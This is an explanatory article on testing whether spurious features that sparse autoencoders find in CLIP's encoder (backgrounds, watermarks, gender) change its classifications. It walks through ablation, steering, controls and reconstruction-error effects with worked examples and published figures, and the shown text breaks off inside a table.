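# Do the spurious features found by sparse dictionaries in CLIP drive its predictions?

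## CLIP, sparse dictionaries and the difference between encoding a feature and using it

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One turns an image into a vector, the other turns text into a vector of the same length, and comparing the two vectors measures how well the text describes the image. People use CLIP to classify images without training a classifier, and as the visual component of systems that caption or search pictures. More recently, researchers have begun to analyze its image encoder with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some of those directions correspond to properties a classifier shouldn't rely on: watermarks, written words, the scenery behind a bird, a person's gender. Finding such a direction shows that the encoder represents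 the property, but testing whether any classification depends on it takes a different kind of experiment.

### Two ways to get a class out of an embedding

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*) trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet, without labelling the images by hand. Each training step scores every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs against every text, then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower the rest. This objective favors encoding any feature that helps match an image with its caption. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*) explain CLIP's strong response to printed text and faces this way.

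The image encoder, hereafter "the encoder", is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds one extra vector called the class token. A stack of layers then updates all the vectors, and a linear projection of the final class token gives the image embedding.

Zero-shot classification needs nothing more than this embedding and some text. For each class the user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the text encoder embeds it. Write u for the image embedding and w for the embedding of one class's prompt. The score of that class is the cosine of the angle between them:

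sim(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. Dividing the scores by a temperature constant and applying a softmax converts them to probabilities without changing which class ranks first. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder.

A linear probe is also a linear classifier on the same embeddings, but its class weights w are trained on labelled examples of the task while the encoder stays fixed. On ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, to 85.4%, by switching from prompts to a probe. Average accuracy fell slightly on seven other datasets that show similar objects under different conditions. They asked whether the ImageNet improvement came from exploiting spurious correlations, but did not settle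 the question. They also warned that a zero-shot classifier can still exploit any correlation that its pretraining data shares with the test data.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and the worst group

A spurious feature is an image property that correlates with a class in some data but does not define the class. Whether a property is spurious depends partly on the task. Water, for example, is spurious for identifying a bird but essential for identifying a landscape.

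Waterbirds is one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this field. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has enough images of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

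In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the correlation was already in the data. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the spurious attribute, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Some studies instead classify gender and treat blond hair as the spurious attribute. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, so their CelebA figures are not directly comparable with most others.

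Class and spurious attribute divide Waterbirds into four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. It is useful because a classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on rare groups. A rule that used only the background, for example, would score 95% on images mixed in the training proportions but 0% on both rare groups. An ordinary image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had a smaller gap, with 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, the same training method gave 94.8% and 41.1%.

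A low worst-group score can have more than one cause. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, tested the most obvious one, the background, by erasing it from the images and running zero-shot CLIP again. Accuracy rose in both rare groups and fell for waterbirds on water across three versions of the encoder, so the background does affect the output. But because the experiment changes only the pixels, it cannot show which part of the encoder's internal representation carries the effect.

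### What a sparse autoencoder adds

The encoder's individual neurons, which are the separate coordinates of an activation vector, are hard to interpret because the images that most strongly activate a given neuron often show several unrelated subjects. This is called polysemanticity.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, the assumption that a network represents more features than it has neurons, each as a direction in activation space. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and photographs differ in far more ways than that. If the network represents more than 768 features, their directions have to overlap, and most will have components along many neurons. The directions for "lake" and "newsprint" may then share a neuron, which responds to either. This overlap causes little interference as long as lakes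 and newsprint seldom appear together.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions themselves. It writes an activation vector x as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ + b + ε

Each vⱼ is a fixed direction, usually of length one, and aⱼ is the amount of it present in this image. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary doesn't reproduce.

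Training the SAE leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. To make ε small, it adjusts the directions, the offset and a small network that computes the activations aⱼ from x. Making ε small would be nearly useless as the only goal, because tens of thousands of directions can describe 768 numbers exactly in endless ways, and there is no reason for any of them to mean anything. Sparsity narrows the choice by allowing only a few activations to be nonzero for any one input. Some SAEs penalize the sum of the activations, while others keep the k largest and set the rest to zero. Joseph and colleagues expand 768 dimensions into 49,152 latents. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, use 30,000 latents and allow 64 to be active per image.

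Researchers name the latents after this procedure, either by looking at the images that activate each one most or by using software to match those images to a list of words. Joseph and colleagues show neurons whose top images are a jumble, beside latents whose top images share blond hair, a water background or lettering. But according to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a latent for a broad concept can fail to activate on some instances of that concept, because a narrower latent already covers them and activating both would reduce sparsity. A latent named "water" may therefore be only one of several that represent water.

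### Encoded and used

If a latent activates only on watermarked photographs, then the encoder encodes watermarks. A classifier uses them if changing that latent alone would change its output. The images that activate the latent most strongly cannot establish this, however consistent they are. Dreyer and colleagues criticize earlier SAE work on CLIP for explaining what latents represent but not how they influence particular predictions.

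A model can encode a feature without using it, and the clearest demonstrations come from language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model that predicts words. Using BERT's activations, a simple classifier could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase. Always guessing the more common answer would give 59%. They then removed every direction from which such a classifier could recover the information. Removing it at that point in the model did not harm word prediction, where accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

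Parts of speech were about as easy to decode, at 92% accuracy for a coarse set of categories, but removing them cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. The result is convincing because deleting the same number of directions at random, which also does some damage, only lowered accuracy to 89.7%. Across the six properties in the study, how easily a classifier could decode a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt word prediction.

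In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. Classifiers could still recover tense from the models' representations about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. Similarly, when someone applies CLIP to a narrow task, its embedding contains a lot of information that helped match images to captions but that the task does not need.

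### Why the answer depends on the output

For CLIP there is a complication that a model with a single fixed output does not have. Take the simplest case, an SAE that decomposes the image embedding u itself, and two classes with weights w₁ and w₂ (scaled to length one if they come from prompts). Class 1 wins when u · (w₁ − w₂) is positive. Setting latent j to zero removes aⱼvⱼ from u, and so reduces the lead of class 1 by

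aⱼ (w₁ − w₂) · vⱼ

The first factor depends on the image and the encoder, while the second depends on the classifier. If vⱼ is perpendicular to w₁ − w₂, the latent does not affect the decision, however active it is. Most SAEs on CLIP are applied to layers before the embedding. The layers in between make this calculation approximate, but the latent's effect still depends on the classifier.

A watermark latent might not affect the choice between "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of a fish", because the two text embeddings hardly differ along its direction. Training a probe on a collection where most of the truck pictures carry one stock agency's watermark will push w₁ − w₂ towards the watermark direction, since that lowers the error. The watermark then affects the probe's prediction but not the text-based classifier's, even though the image has the same embedding and the same active latent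 in both cases.

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, show how large the difference can be. They fed identical CLIP embeddings to a zero-shot classifier and to a linear probe:

| Classifier | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 92.2% | 36.6% | 81.9% | 74.0% |
| Linear probe | 93.5% | 7.9% | 94.7% | 11.9% |

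The probe raises average accuracy on both benchmarks but reduces accuracy in the worst group to nearly zero. The embeddings do contain information about the rare groups, because a small nonlinear network trained on the same vectors reached 60.8% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group. Probes don't always fail this way. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reduced other image models' reliance on backgrounds by retraining only the final linear layer. The failure seems to depend mostly on the probe's training data.

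Zero-shot CLIP's predictions also depend on the prompt. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), adding the spurious attribute to the class prompts raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9% for one large CLIP model. The same change on Waterbirds lowered it slightly, from 26.5% to 25.4%. A claim that CLIP uses gender to judge hair colour therefore needs to include the prompt used.

Features that CLIP encodes but doesn't use matter in a way they wouldn't elsewhere, because people routinely train new classifiers on top of its encoder. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes whether a language model already uses a property from whether someone could fine-tune it to do so, and treats only the former as relevant to explaining the model. With CLIP, a new classifier could use a watermark latent that affects no current prompt, and Kauffmann and colleagues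 warn that many downstream tasks can inherit a flaw in a shared encoder.

Which of the discovered features matter depends on the output being measured and how change in it is measured. A latent may shift every class score slightly without changing any prediction, or it may change a few predictions, all in one small group, with little effect on average accuracy. The tests themselves also have limits. Zeroing one latent may leave the same information available in a near-duplicate, and it may disturb features unrelated to the label. It also leaves the SAE's reconstruction error untouched. How much the learned dictionary contributes is also in some doubt. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs on CLIP with randomly initialised ones. If a random dictionary passes a test equally well, that test is weak evidence that training has found the features the encoder uses.

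## How a feature is ablated, clamped or steered

To find out whether a classification depends on a latent, researchers run the same image through the encoder twice, the second time with that latent's activation changed, and compare the outputs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image up to the layer where the SAE applies. This gives an activation vector x for each token, meaning the class token and every patch.
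2. Encode x with the SAE and read off the latent's activation, a_old.
3. Choose a new activation, a_new.
4. Write the change back into the vector along the latent's direction v: x' = x + (a_new − a_old) v
5. Run the remaining layers on x' and compare the class scores with those from the untouched run.

Step 4 adds only the difference, so the other latents' contributions and the error term don't change. If a_new equals a_old, the output doesn't change either. Experimenters usually edit every token, because a background covers many patches and attention in the later layers could carry information about it from any unedited patch to the class token. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) edits every token in SigLIP, an image and text encoder similar to CLIP. After the last layer, editing the class token is enough.

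### A duck in a forest

Suppose the image embedding has just two axes, "waterbird shape" and "land background", and a perfect SAE has one latent for each. A photograph of a duck in a forest has the embedding (2, 1.5). The text vector for "waterbird" is (1, 0), and the one for "landbird" is (0.6, 0.8), which has a large background component because the text encoder associates landbirds with land. The scores are

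waterbird: 2 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 2.0

landbird: 2 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4

CLIP classifies the image as a landbird. Setting the background latent to zero changes the embedding to (2, 0) and the scores to 2.0 for waterbird and 1.2 for landbird, so the prediction changes to waterbird. The edit changed only the background latent, so the background was responsible for the mistake. With an imperfect dictionary, the same edit could remove too little of the background, or some of the bird.

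### Choosing the new activation

The usual interventions differ in what they write back into the model. Here a is the latent's activation on the input image, and ā is its average over a dataset.

| Intervention | Edited vector x' | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | x − a v | Does the feature's presence in this image affect the output? |
| Mean ablation | x + (ā − a) v | Does it matter that this image has more or less of the feature than average? |
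| Clamping | x + (c − a) v | What would the output be if every image had the feature at level c? |
| Additive steering | x + λ v | Which way does more of the feature push the output? |
| Projection | x − V Vᵀ x | Does the output depend on anything encoded along these directions? |

Zero is a sensible reference value for a sparse latent, because most images have that value anyway, but it is less sensible for a latent that is active almost everywhere or a neuron whose usual value is far from zero. Mean ablation is less disruptive in those cases, but its result depends on which images supply the average. If the land-background latent is 1.5 in half of those images and 0 in the rest, the mean is 0.75, the duck's landbird score falls to 1.8, and CLIP's prediction flips to waterbird. With the same duck image and encoder, if the latent is 1.5 in three quarters of the averaged images, the mean is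 1.125, the landbird score is 2.1, and CLIP still predicts landbird.

Clamping sets a feature to the same value in every image, so the edit is large where the feature was absent and small where it was already strong. Additive steering shifts every image's vector by the same amount. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) use a variant that amplifies all of an image's active latents at once and then rescales the vector to its original length. Since all the latents grow in proportion, this moves the image away from roughly the average image, with some added reconstruction error. Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, rose from 61.1% to 64.5% for one version of CLIP. This suggests that the latents jointly have some influence on the output, but the experiment can't identify which ones are responsible.

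Projection removes the directions spanned by the columns of V, which are perpendicular unit vectors. With a single direction v, projection subtracts (v · x) v, whereas zero ablation subtracts a v. The two give the same result in the duck example because its axes are perpendicular, but real SAE directions overlap. Suppose "forest" and "grass" latents both have activation 1 and their directions have a cosine of 0.5. Zeroing "forest" removes 1 unit along its direction, while projection removes 1.5, including half a unit that came from "grass". Projection also changes the representations of images on which the "forest" latent is inactive. Elazar and colleagues used projection to remove grammatical properties from BERT.

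### Whether a feature does matter or only could

Ablating a feature at its natural activations tests whether it affects predictions, while clamping it to an extreme value shows only what it could do if it were that active. Suppose a watermark latent's direction has a weight of 0.05 in the difference between two class vectors, and its activation never exceeds 2 on real images. The latent contributes at most 0.1 to the margin between the classes, so ablating it could change the prediction only when they are nearly tied. Clamping it at 150 would raise its contribution to 7.5, which would determine the prediction for almost every image.

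Joseph and colleagues clamp CLIP latents at 150 on all patches to measure how far each can move the output. They found that larger values had no further effect. Their count of steerable latents is therefore the number of features that could affect the output.

Ablation can also miss an influence that steering reveals. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network placed some pairs of features on the same axis with opposite signs, and the SAE learned one latent for both. The latent activates for one feature and stays at zero for the other, so ablating it has exactly zero effect on the second feature. In five such pairs, steering along the latent still moved the second feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. A null result from ablation therefore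 shows that the latent wasn't carrying the feature on those inputs, but the network may still use the feature.

### Scores, flips and accuracy

The most sensitive outcome is the change in score. The margin between two classes is safer to use than one class's score. In the duck example, removing the background latent leaves the waterbird score at 2.0. But CLIP ranks classes by cosine, and the waterbird cosine rises from 0.8 to 1.0 because the image vector shrinks from length 2.5 to length 2. That cosine alone would suggest that the background latent opposes "waterbird", although the two are perpendicular.

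A signed average of score changes over images can also make a latent with large effects look inert, because increases on some images cancel decreases on others. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same latents across many prompts in a language model and found that few of them changed the output in one consistent direction.

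Counting flipped predictions is closer to what a user cares about, but whether an image flips depends on how close the scores of the competing classes were before the edit. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of computing latent activations in a language model, adjusting the edits to the same total size. The effects on the margin between two answers differed by only 0.18 on average, but 11 of the 175 flips produced by the reference method did not occur with the alternative.

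Accuracy shows even less, because corrections and new errors cancel out. A sparrow in the same forest, with embedding (1, 1.5), scores 1.0 for waterbird and 1.8 for landbird, so it is classified correctly. Zeroing the background changes these scores to 1.0 and 0.6, which misclassifies the sparrow as a waterbird but corrects the duck. Both predictions have changed, yet accuracy over the two images is still 50%, and worst-group accuracy is still 0%.

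Overall and worst-group accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In one of Joseph and colleagues' Waterbirds runs, ablating latents chosen for their link to the background raised overall accuracy from 68.8% to 72.0% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 21.7%. Margins and prediction flips are better evidence of whether the classifier uses a feature. Worst-group accuracy is useful for the more practical question of whether removing the feature helps where the classifier is weakest.

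### What to compare the effect with

Almost any edit to a network's activations does some damage, so an effect means little without a control. The simplest control is to ablate the same number of random latents. When Joseph and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed at or very near its original value in nearly every layer. This control is easy to beat because most latents in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given image, and zeroing them changes nothing. But in the same SAE and layer that produced the 72.0% above, random ablation cut overall accuracy to 64.2%, so a shift of three or four points there is not strong evidence of a specific effect.

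A better control uses random latents that are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports this test on 26 latents that seemed to be involved when a language model corrects itself. Ablating them reduced the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating matched random latents, in three draws, gave a rate of 4.2%, so the drop was not a general effect of switching off active latents.

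Sets of features with matched activations can still produce edits of different sizes, because overlapping directions add up to a longer vector than perpendicular ones. The size of an edit can strongly affect the result. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in a model of brain recordings, filtering out one frequency band changed SAE activations 7.33 times as much as a sham filter did, but only 1.42 times as much once the two filters were matched for how much they distorted the signal. But a smaller edit can sometimes have a larger effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave a language model the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the latent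 ranked 23rd, an edit a quarter as large, raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Ablating neurons instead of latents tests whether the SAE was needed. Joseph and colleagues choose both by the same rule, selecting those with higher average activation on images with the spurious attribute. If ablating neurons works just as well, the experiment still shows that CLIP uses the attribute, but it gives no reason to prefer the SAE.

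Li also tested whether an effect belongs to the encoder or to one training run of the SAE. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points, paired latents with similar directions, and ablated each member of a pair separately. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the first. Depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the pairs. Trained dictionaries therefore capture something reproducible, but an ablation result for one latent may not hold after retraining the SAE.

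Images that lack the feature are a useful control only for some interventions. If the latent is inactive on them, zero ablation changes nothing, so its effect is always zero. If the latent is active, the control can show that it also responds to something else, as when a "watermark" latent activates on fences. Mean ablation, projection and steering do change the activations on these images, so worse predictions there suggest that the intervention affects more than the feature.

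Researchers can also test a feature by editing the image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurs the patch where a latent is most active and compares the result with blurring a random patch. This avoids unnatural internal activations, but it cannot isolate one feature because a patch contains everything visible at that spot. The paper therefore also suppresses the latent itself.

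### One latent at a time or several together

Suppose the SAE has split the duck's land background into four latents with the same direction, each with activation 0.375. Zeroing any one of them reduces the landbird score from 2.4 to 2.1, which still beats waterbird's 2.0. Zeroing any two reduces it to 1.8 and flips the prediction to waterbird. A researcher who ablated latents one at a time and counted flips would conclude that none of the four matters.

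Such splits are common. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. Larger dictionaries tend to split features further.

*MinShap* (2026) expresses the dependence on other latents with a formula. Let f_S be the output when the model keeps only the latents in a set S. What latent j adds to that set is the average over inputs of

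f_{S ∪ {j}} − f_S

Ablating one latent measures this quantity when S contains all the others. For the duck, restoring the four background latents one by one changes the answer when the third is restored, regardless of the order. Restoring the fourth doesn't change the answer again, and single ablation tests only this last step because the other three latents are already present.

In this example, the latents' effects on the landbird score do add up. Each of the four contributes 0.3, for a total of 1.2, because no layers follow the edit. In a real encoder, a later unit might activate if either of two latents is present. Ablating one would then change nothing, while ablating both would remove the unit's whole effect. If the unit activates only when both are present, ablating either one removes the whole effect, so the two separate effects add up to twice the effect of ablating both.

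Later layers can also compensate for a deleted latent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted language-model latents that respond to a single word and tracked how highly the model then ranked that word. For one family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. The model compensated less well for the loss of latents from two other families. The apparent importance of a single latent therefore depends partly on the dictionary's training.

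Ablating latents together accounts for redundancy among them but doesn't show which ones matter. If removing 50 background latents changes CLIP's prediction for the duck image, perhaps only three of them were responsible.

### Activations that no image produces

All these interventions assume that the later layers process the edited vector as they would one from a real image. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a tiny network to show how this assumption can fail. The network outputs "class A" if any of its three hidden units is active. One unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is active only if the result is positive. On the four natural inputs the result is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit is inactive on all of them.

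Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), makes the sum for that unit 0.5. The network switches to class A, although both units that normally detect class A stay inactive, so the intervention produces the expected answer through a mechanism that no real input uses.

Clamping a latent to an extreme value can produce activations unlike those that occur naturally, but so can setting it to an ordinary value. Grant and colleagues point out that if natural activations fill a circle, combining the x-coordinate of one point with the y-coordinate of another can give a point outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal by itself. Similarly, zeroing a "bird" latent while leaving "beak" and "feathers" active may create a combination that CLIP has never processed.

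It is uncertain how often this corrupts real experiments. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in language models, each inactive on every test prompt, then checked which successful interventions relied on them. Measuring the distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour did not help identify these interventions. On one of the two tasks, they tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others did. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention, a trained search that excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These experiments transferred or optimized activations in language models, so the rates may not apply to SAE latents in CLIP. Checking for units outside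 their normal range also misses unusual combinations of individually normal values.

Keeping a latent within its observed range is still a sensible precaution. Guo and colleagues estimated each latent's effect from the model's response to very small changes, then compared the estimate with the actual effect of steering. At the largest activation seen in the data, the estimate had the right sign for nearly every latent. At five times that activation, for most latents, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size.

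## How reconstruction error distorts the measured effect

An SAE never reproduces an activation vector exactly, so anyone who ablates a latent has to decide what to do with the error term ε, the part the SAE missed. The five-step procedure above edits the original vector, so ε passes to later layers unchanged. The alternative is to replace the original vector with the SAE's reconstruction, x̂ = x − ε, and zero the latent there, which also removes ε. Either choice can give the wrong answer about whether a feature matters.

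### The duck with an incomplete dictionary

The duck in the forest had the embedding (2, 1.5), meaning 2 units of waterbird shape and 1.5 of land background. CLIP scored it 2.0 for waterbird and 2.4 for landbird, and zeroing the background latent of a perfect SAE corrected the prediction. Now suppose the background latent captures only 0.4 of the 1.5 units and leaves the other 1.1 in the reconstruction error.

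If the experimenter drops the error, the classifier receives (2, 0.4). The landbird score falls to 2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.52, so the prediction flips to waterbird before any ablation. Zeroing the latent then lowers the score to 1.2. An experimenter who compares this with the original 2.4 will attribute a drop of 1.2 to the latent, which accounts for only 0.32. Ablating a watermark latent that is inactive on this image would also appear to flip the prediction, which is a false positive.

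If the experimenter keeps the error, zeroing the latent gives (2, 1.1) and a landbird score of 2.08. That is still above 2.0, so the prediction doesn't change, and the background seems not to have caused the mistake. This is a false negative, because the prediction changes only when the vector loses more than 0.5 units of background, and the latent holds only 0.4.

| Experiment | Landbird score before | Landbird score after | Prediction |
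|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect SAE | 2.40 | 1.20 | landbird → waterbird |
| Error dropped, compared with the original | 2.40 | 1.20 | landbird → waterbird |
| Error dropped, compared with the intact reconstruction | 1.52 | 1.20 | waterbird → waterbird |
| Error kept | 2.40 | 2.08 | landbird → landbird |

The top two rows are identical, so this outcome alone can't distinguish a perfect SAE from one that found about a quarter of the background.

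The same thing in symbols: let g be the landbird text vector minus the waterbird text vector, so that g · x is landbird's lead. Dropping the error and zeroing a latent with activation a and direction v reduces that lead by

g · ε + a (g · v)

For the duck this is 0.88 + 0.32 = 1.20. The term g · ε is the same whichever latent the experimenter ablates. It can make every latent in the dictionary look important on this image or, with the opposite sign, cancel a real effect.

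### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to use the intact reconstruction as the baseline. The subtraction then removes g · ε and leaves the latent's own contribution, 0.32. But counting flips no longer works for this image, because the reconstruction has already changed the prediction. Also, if the SAE is applied to an earlier layer, the remaining layers receive x̂ and may not process it normally, so a latent's effect there need not match its effect in the original model.

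Keeping the reconstruction error avoids this problem because the baseline is then the unmodified encoder. In their language-model experiments, Hoang and colleagues encoded the activation, zeroed the chosen latents, decoded, and added the original error back. On one task, ablating nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. A large effect under this design is good evidence because the error can't have produced it, but a small effect is ambiguous because the error may still contain most of the feature.

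A third option is to take only the direction v from the SAE and subtract λv from the original vector, with λ larger than the latent's activation. Subtracting 0.6 units of background from the duck corrects the prediction. But λ is hard to choose, because the true amount of background is known only in the toy example, where it is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from a bird on a plain white background would push the background component to −1.5, a meaningless value. Projection would set the amount automatically here, since the missing background happens to lie along v. If the SAE had missed a part of the background that points in another direction, such as foliage when the latent mostly represents soil, neither method would remove it.

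### What reconstruction does to CLIP's accuracy

Chatzoudis and colleagues directly measured how dropping the error affects zero-shot classification. They trained SAEs on the class token, using unlabelled images from each dataset, and then classified images with the reconstructed token in place of the original. They tested CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts the image into patches 32 pixels wide, and ViT-B/16, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. Besides CIFAR-100, they used Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species that also supplies the birds in Waterbirds. All figures are percentages.

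| Dataset and encoder | Unmodified CLIP | All layers reconstructed | Final layer reconstructed | Final layer, latents × 1.5 | Additive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, B/32 | 61.07 | 58.01 | 58.22 | 62.69 | 64.52 |
| CIFAR-100, B/16 | 63.96 | 64.05 | 63.42 | 66.81 | 68.08 |
| CUB-200, B/32 | 51.76 | 47.45 | 48.08 | 49.41 | 52.69 |
| CUB-200, B/16 | 55.06 | 51.81 | 51.43 | 53.28 | 56.14 |
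| Tiny-ImageNet, B/32 | 56.64 | 30.56 | 36.33 | 39.49 | 58.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, B/16 | 61.08 | 52.96 | 54.84 | 58.81 | 62.92 |

Eleven of the twelve plain reconstructions lowered accuracy, by between 0.5 and 26 percentage points, and the other raised it by 0.09 points. Many reported effects of ablating spurious features are a few points, so an experiment that drops the reconstruction error can easily measure mostly the effect of dropping it.

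In the column with latents multiplied by 1.5, the measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with unmodified CLIP, this amplification lowered accuracy in four of the six settings. Compared with the intact final-layer reconstruction, it raised accuracy in all six, by 1.3 to 4.5 points. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/32, accuracy was 17 points lower than with unmodified CLIP but 3 points higher than with the intact reconstruction.

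The additive steering described earlier raised accuracy everywhere, by 0.9 to 4.1 points. With b for the SAE's constant offset, which is close to the average activation, and α for the overall strength, the steered vector before rescaling is

x + α (x − b) − α ε

The error still has a weight of α, but the image vector has a weight of 1 + α. At α = 1, the error is half as large relative to the image vector as it is in a plain reconstruction. The gain is weak evidence about the dictionary, because anyone could compute the term α (x − b) in the formula from the average activation, without an SAE, and the sparse decomposition adds only error to it.

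Chatzoudis and colleagues measure that error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared length of ε divided by the squared distance of x from the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU above 1 is worse than always returning the average. They trained one general SAE on all three datasets and steered with it. On CIFAR-100, its FVU was about 0.21 and accuracy rose by around 4 points. On CUB-200, its FVU was about 1.93, even though it had been trained on that dataset, and accuracy fell by 3 points for one encoder and 6 for the other.

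They then used FVU as a filter, leaving an image unsteered if its FVU was above a threshold. This worked well on aircraft photographs, where steering every image had cut accuracy from 24.9% to 18.6%. The strictest threshold blocked all steering and so restored the original accuracy. It also blocked all steering on food photographs, where steering every image would have helped slightly. On satellite images it allowed steering on 54% of images, and accuracy ended at 30.4%, below both the original 31.6% and the 30.8% without a filter. A high FVU therefore suggests that steering may reduce accuracy, but doesn't reliably predict that it will.

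### When reconstruction helps

Other dictionaries reduce accuracy much less in similar encoders. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) uses sparse networks that predict a layer's output from features at that layer and earlier ones. Replacing CLIP's class token with their predictions left accuracy nearly unchanged or slightly higher on three datasets, including CIFAR-100, with the same two encoder sizes. The large losses on Tiny-ImageNet are therefore due more to those particular SAEs than to any general sensitivity of CLIP to having its activations replaced.

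Reconstruction can even improve the output. In *Prisma*, which presents a software toolkit for studying vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that some SAEs on CLIP's class token lowered the classification loss, and that the improvement grew in later layers. They suggest that the SAE removes noise, but say that the mechanism is unclear. If accuracy rises in a debiasing experiment that drops the reconstruction error and zeroes a "water background" latent, the reconstruction may have produced the whole gain. Ruling that out requires a run with the reconstruction and no ablation.

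*ScopeSAE* (2026) offers an explanation for a similar improvement in language models. The part its SAE discards is almost perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction, with an average cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value. Removing a very small amount of this part has practically no effect on the prediction, but removing all of it can still change how later layers respond. When the researchers split the discarded part in two and added each piece back separately, they traced the improvement to removing the perpendicular piece.

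Selecting which latents to keep can also improve performance. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) rebuilt CLIP's internal vectors from only the 10 or 50 latents most often active for each class, and beat unmodified CLIP on satellite images and textures. But the method chose each class's latents using the dataset's training images, so the gain combines the effect of leaving out the reconstruction error with the effect of adding information about the classes.

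### Why explained variance is a poor guide

Papers usually report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, as evidence of an SAE's quality. Joseph and colleagues also report how each SAE affects the model's output, and the two measures often conflict. The rows below are for their SAEs on CLIP's MLP outputs. An MLP is a small network inside each transformer layer, and the layer adds the MLP's output to every token's vector. The loss is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the correct class a higher probability.

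| MLP output | Explained variance | Loss, unmodified | Loss, reconstructed | Loss, output zeroed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
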